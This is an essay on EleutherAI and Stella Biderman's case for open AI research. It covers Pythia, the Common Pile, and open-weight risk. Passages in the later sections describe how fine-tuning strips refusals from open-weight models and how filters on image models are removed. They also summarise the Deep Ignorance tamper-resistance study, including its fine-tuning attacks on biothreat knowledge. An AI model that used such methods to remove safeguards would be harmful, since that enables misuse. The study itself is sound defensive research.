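Beginners can now join EleutherAI through a separate programme, the Summer of Open AI Research (SOAR). For five weeks each year, people with little research experience work online on open science projects with mentors from the staff and the wider community. Biderman announced a "Summer of Open Science" on EleutherAI's blog in July 2025, and a retrospective on SOAR appeared there in May 2026.

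## What Biderman says EleutherAI is for

Biderman runs EleutherAI because of a view about who should be able to study AI. She gave much of the argument in her statement to the Senate forum, and EleutherAI's mission statement supplies most of the rest. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Large AI models matter a great deal, and EleutherAI calls them "both highly promising and potentially dangerous".
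2. Using a model isn't enough to understand it. Researchers need the weights, and for many questions, as Biderman told the senators, they need the training data too. To see how a model learns, they also need checkpoints.
3. The people who sell a model should not decide who may study it. EleutherAI does not want decisions about AI left to the staff of "a handful of companies".
4. Companies won't provide this access unprompted, because "all incentives point towards making less open systems", in Biderman's words.
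5. Independent researchers therefore have to provide it, and non-profits like EleutherAI can do so without a product to protect.

If a model produces a clever proof, it's hard to tell from the weights alone whether the proof is new or was in the training data. Someone who also has the data can search it for the proof. Biderman pointed out that writers can search EleutherAI's training data in the same way to find out whether it includes their own work.

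Biderman said that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test the limits of their models, which supports her fear of leaving those companies in charge. But she also said that every month she spoke with another organisation that would love to be more open but that unclear copyright law held back. If so, some of the secrecy comes from fear of lawsuits, and changing the law might do more to end it than non-profits could.

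The last step is also weaker than the others. Universities and government laboratories could do the same work, and Biderman asked the senators to fund more of it. She told them EleutherAI was the only American non-profit with expertise in training very large language models. That was a reason to support EleutherAI in 2023, but it doesn't show that a non-profit had to do the work.

### From building models to studying them

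EleutherAI first tried to solve the access problem by building the models itself. That made sense while hardly anyone else was publishing them. By the end of 2022, several groups had released models larger than GPT-NeoX-20B, and EleutherAI felt that "the torch had been passed". It could now do the research it had wanted large models for.

EleutherAI wrote that this "was always the plan". Biderman similarly said on the podcast *Changelog Interviews* in June 2023 that the group began training large models "mostly because we wanted to study them", according to *Stella Biderman on The Information Bottleneck* (2026), a collection of quotations from her interviews. This simplifies the history somewhat, because the project started as a joke, but safety research was already among its reasons for release in 2021.

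EleutherAI kept training models, but it chose ones that other groups had neglected. Its Polyglot project released a series of Korean models at a time when nearly every model with over a billion parameters worked in English, Chinese or a large mixture of languages. It also set out to reproduce Minerva, a mathematics model that Google had described in June 2022 but not released. When Biderman mentioned this at a National Academies workshop, a dozen academics thanked her afterwards.

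Pythia is the clearest example of the new purpose. Biderman said on *Changelog Interviews* that it began with the question of what a set of language models would look like if it were designed for science from the ground up. The first release had models ranging from 19 million to 13 billion parameters. All were trained on the same data in the same order, and according to Mozilla, more than 140 checkpoints were saved during training. Biderman said other people could reproduce the training exactly.

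One question she raised with the senators was what makes a model more likely to repeat long passages of its training data word for word. A researcher might suspect that a model remembers best what it read last. With Pythia, the researcher can test this as follows:

- Look up when each passage appeared in training.
- Give the finished model the first few words of early and late passages, and count how often it continues them exactly.
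- Repeat the test on earlier checkpoints, to see when the model picked up each passage and whether it later lost it.
- Repeat everything on a larger Pythia model. Both models read the same text in the same order, so a difference in their training data can't explain a difference in the results.

A researcher using an ordinary open-weight model has the finished model but no reliable list of its training data. EleutherAI's early research with Pythia was mostly about memorisation of training data. Other projects studied how models pick up social biases from their data, and whether they are more accurate about things that the data mentions more often.

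In 2023, Biderman criticized most interpretability research for taking finished models as given. She thought people who wanted to design better models needed to know how models change as they learn. The Pythia models are too small to show how abilities that appear only in large models develop. A trend across their sizes may suggest what happens in a much larger model, but it might not hold at that scale.

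### Does the argument still hold in 2026?

Anyone who wants a strong model can now download one. In a 1 September ranking in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the four most capable models were closed and the next four were open-weight. The report estimates that open models can complete tasks of a given length about four and a half months after closed models can. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

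Companies have released the weights of many models for their own reasons, which counts against the claim that they won't provide access unprompted. A researcher who wants to look inside a finished model no longer needs EleutherAI to build one.

The companies have been much less generous with data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. The recipe must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent model, but it doesn't have to include the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's report have a licence the organisation approves, but that weights alone don't give people what they need to study or modify a system.

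Neither the Open Source Initiative nor Mozilla is neutral. The Open Source Initiative wrote the definition, and Mozilla worked with EleutherAI on a January 2025 paper about good practice for open datasets. But it is easy to check whether a developer has published its data recipe.

Fully open models exist outside Mozilla's sixteen. A Swiss public consortium trained one on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Kyle O'Brien, a safety researcher who is building a new lab, Geodesic Research, recommends the model papers of Ai2, Stanford's Marin project and Nvidia alongside EleutherAI's. So other groups also explain how they make their models, but researchers still seem to have to choose between the strongest open models and the best documented ones. Biderman's argument still holds, but only for data and checkpoints.

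EleutherAI's answer to the data problem is the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text for training language models. Biderman announced version 0.1 on EleutherAI's website in June 2025. Developers who admit to training on copied books, like those in the original Pile, risk a lawsuit. Using only openly licensed text lets them publish a full list of their training data with much less fear of being sued.

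The Common Pile doesn't require anyone to publish their training data. Most modern books and journalism are not openly licensed, so a company that wants them will still have a reason to train on other text and not disclose it. The dataset is more useful to universities and non-profits, which can now study a model and its data together without taking the same legal risk.

### Weights that nobody can take back

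The usual objection to open-weight models is that their developers lose control of them. A company that finds people using its chatbot to do harm can change the model or ban the users, but it can't do either once people run copies on their own computers. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune it (train it a little further) until it stops refusing harmful requests. The LessWrong article *Navigating the Open Source AI Landscape* cites Stable Diffusion, whose safety filters users can easily remove, and which people have used to "undress" others in pictures.

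Biderman replied in 2023 that closed models are not safe either, and that "their dangers are just hidden". She told the senators that the filters on popular commercial models were better at making the models look safe than at making them safe. That may well have been true, but it only partly answers the criticism, because a company can repair a filter once someone has shown how to get round it, while the developer of an open-weight model can only release a better version and hope people switch.

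In June 2026 Biderman conceded that child sexual abuse material is a clear case where closed models are safer. The output itself is the harm, and giving more people the same model does nothing to protect the victims.

She sees cybersecurity differently, because defenders can use a model to find and fix the flaws that attackers would exploit. In August 2026 she said she saw no reason to think that wide access to AI would favour attackers "in the long run", and that giving defenders access improves security on average. A hospital whose software has not yet been fixed could still be harmed in the meantime. Other supporters of open models have become less confident. In October, Lambert (2026) and Florian Brand discussed whether they had been wrong about the cybersecurity risks of open-weight models in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*.

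EleutherAI has also tried to make open-weight models safer before release. In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about a 2025 study, EleutherAI complains that most safeguards for such models are adapted from ones meant for closed services and are trivial to bypass. For example, a model taught to refuse questions about biological weapons may still have the knowledge in its weights, and fine-tuning can bring it back out. In the study, the researchers tried to keep models from learning that knowledge in the first place.

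The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological threats and others on unfiltered data for comparison. They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or word fragments). *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models resisted these attacks more than ten times better than models with existing safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

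This is a strong result against one kind of attack, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore offers little protection when a model can look things up, and the researchers recommend combining it with other defences. It is also likely to work best for subjects that are easy to separate from other knowledge. Text about dangerous pathogens is easier to separate than text about hacking, which overlaps more with ordinary programming.

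EleutherAI has published the models and invited others to try to break them, noting that the field has no standard tests of how well a model resists tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also treats the subject as unfinished. EleutherAI now runs an Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

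The study also supports Biderman's case for access. The researchers had to choose the models' training data before training began, so they could not have run the experiment on a finished model.

### Could researchers have supervised access instead?

A company could let outside researchers examine its weights, data and checkpoints on its own computers. Those researchers could do much of the research Biderman wants, and no copy would leave the company.

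Biderman's main objection is that the company would choose the researchers. She told the senators that society could not rely on "company-approved outside audits", and gave the example of several academics who had worked with Google on Baldur, a model for formal mathematical reasoning built on Minerva. When the project finished, they lost access to the model they had helped create.

O'Brien reports a milder problem with a closed model, having run into restrictions in Anthropic's model Fable while doing research on safer training. Those restrictions limit what people can use Fable to do rather than who can study it, but they show how a company's rules can get in the way of safety research.

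These are good reasons not to let companies control access, but a public regulator could instead choose the researchers and require companies to admit them. Biderman wanted regulators and researchers to test safety products together. For a model that could help someone cause mass deaths, regulated access looks better than publishing the weights. But it would still exclude most of the people EleutherAI exists to help, because a regulator would probably admit established experts and have little reason to admit a newcomer from Discord with a half-tested idea.

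### Does open research speed up the race?

*Navigating the Open Source AI Landscape* also raises the concern that sharing code speeds up the development of advanced AI by letting people build on each other's work. EleutherAI answered in 2022 that the leading companies already had bigger models.

Biderman's Senate statement makes this answer harder to accept. She called open source researchers the "core innovation engine" of AI and said that the key components of every large language model came from people who had released their work openly. She was asking for money to keep the United States ahead in AI, so she had a reason to stress open research's contribution. But if she was right, open research has helped the leading companies build their models faster, and in claiming credit for that progress she also takes on some responsibility for its speed.

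EleutherAI probably plays only a small part in the race now. The open-weight models a few months behind the leaders come from companies with far more compute, and research on memorisation or tamper resistance is less help in catching up with the leaders than a new training method would be. But EleutherAI still maintains GPT-NeoX, its software for training large models, which anyone can use.

### Biderman's remarks in August 2026

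On the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* in August 2026, Biderman said that if the aim is to make the world as safe as possible, nobody should be developing frontier AI models, "just full stop". Frontier models are the most capable ones of their day. She said the path to a safer world was "to make AIs less agentic", meaning less able to pursue goals and take actions on their own. She had long expected faster progress than most people did, but recent progress had still surprised her.

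*Stella Biderman on The Information Bottleneck* gives each of these remarks as a single sentence, without the preceding question, so she may have qualified them in the conversation. Even so, they are surprising from someone who has spent six years helping to make language models public.

Biderman's comments about what would be safest are consistent with her work at EleutherAI. She cares about more than safety, and in the same interview she said that democracy was important to her and that exporting technology was a critical part of "modern day imperialism". EleutherAI also doesn't build frontier models. Biderman can wish that companies would stop building them and, because they haven't, want outsiders to be able to study the technology.

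Her wish for less agentic AI is harder to combine with open weights. Much of what makes a model an agent comes after its original training, when someone connects it to tools, lets it run for many steps, and perhaps trains it further to finish long tasks. A company can limit this in a model it hosts, but once it publishes the weights, anyone with enough compute can do it. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* wouldn't obviously help, because researchers can't remove independent action from a dataset the way they can remove a topic like biological weapons.

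This matters little for Pythia, whose models are far too weak to make formidable agents, but much more for the open-weight models now a few months behind the frontier. If Biderman wants AI systems to be less agentic, she has a reason to oppose releasing some of those models, even if all their data and checkpoints are released too.
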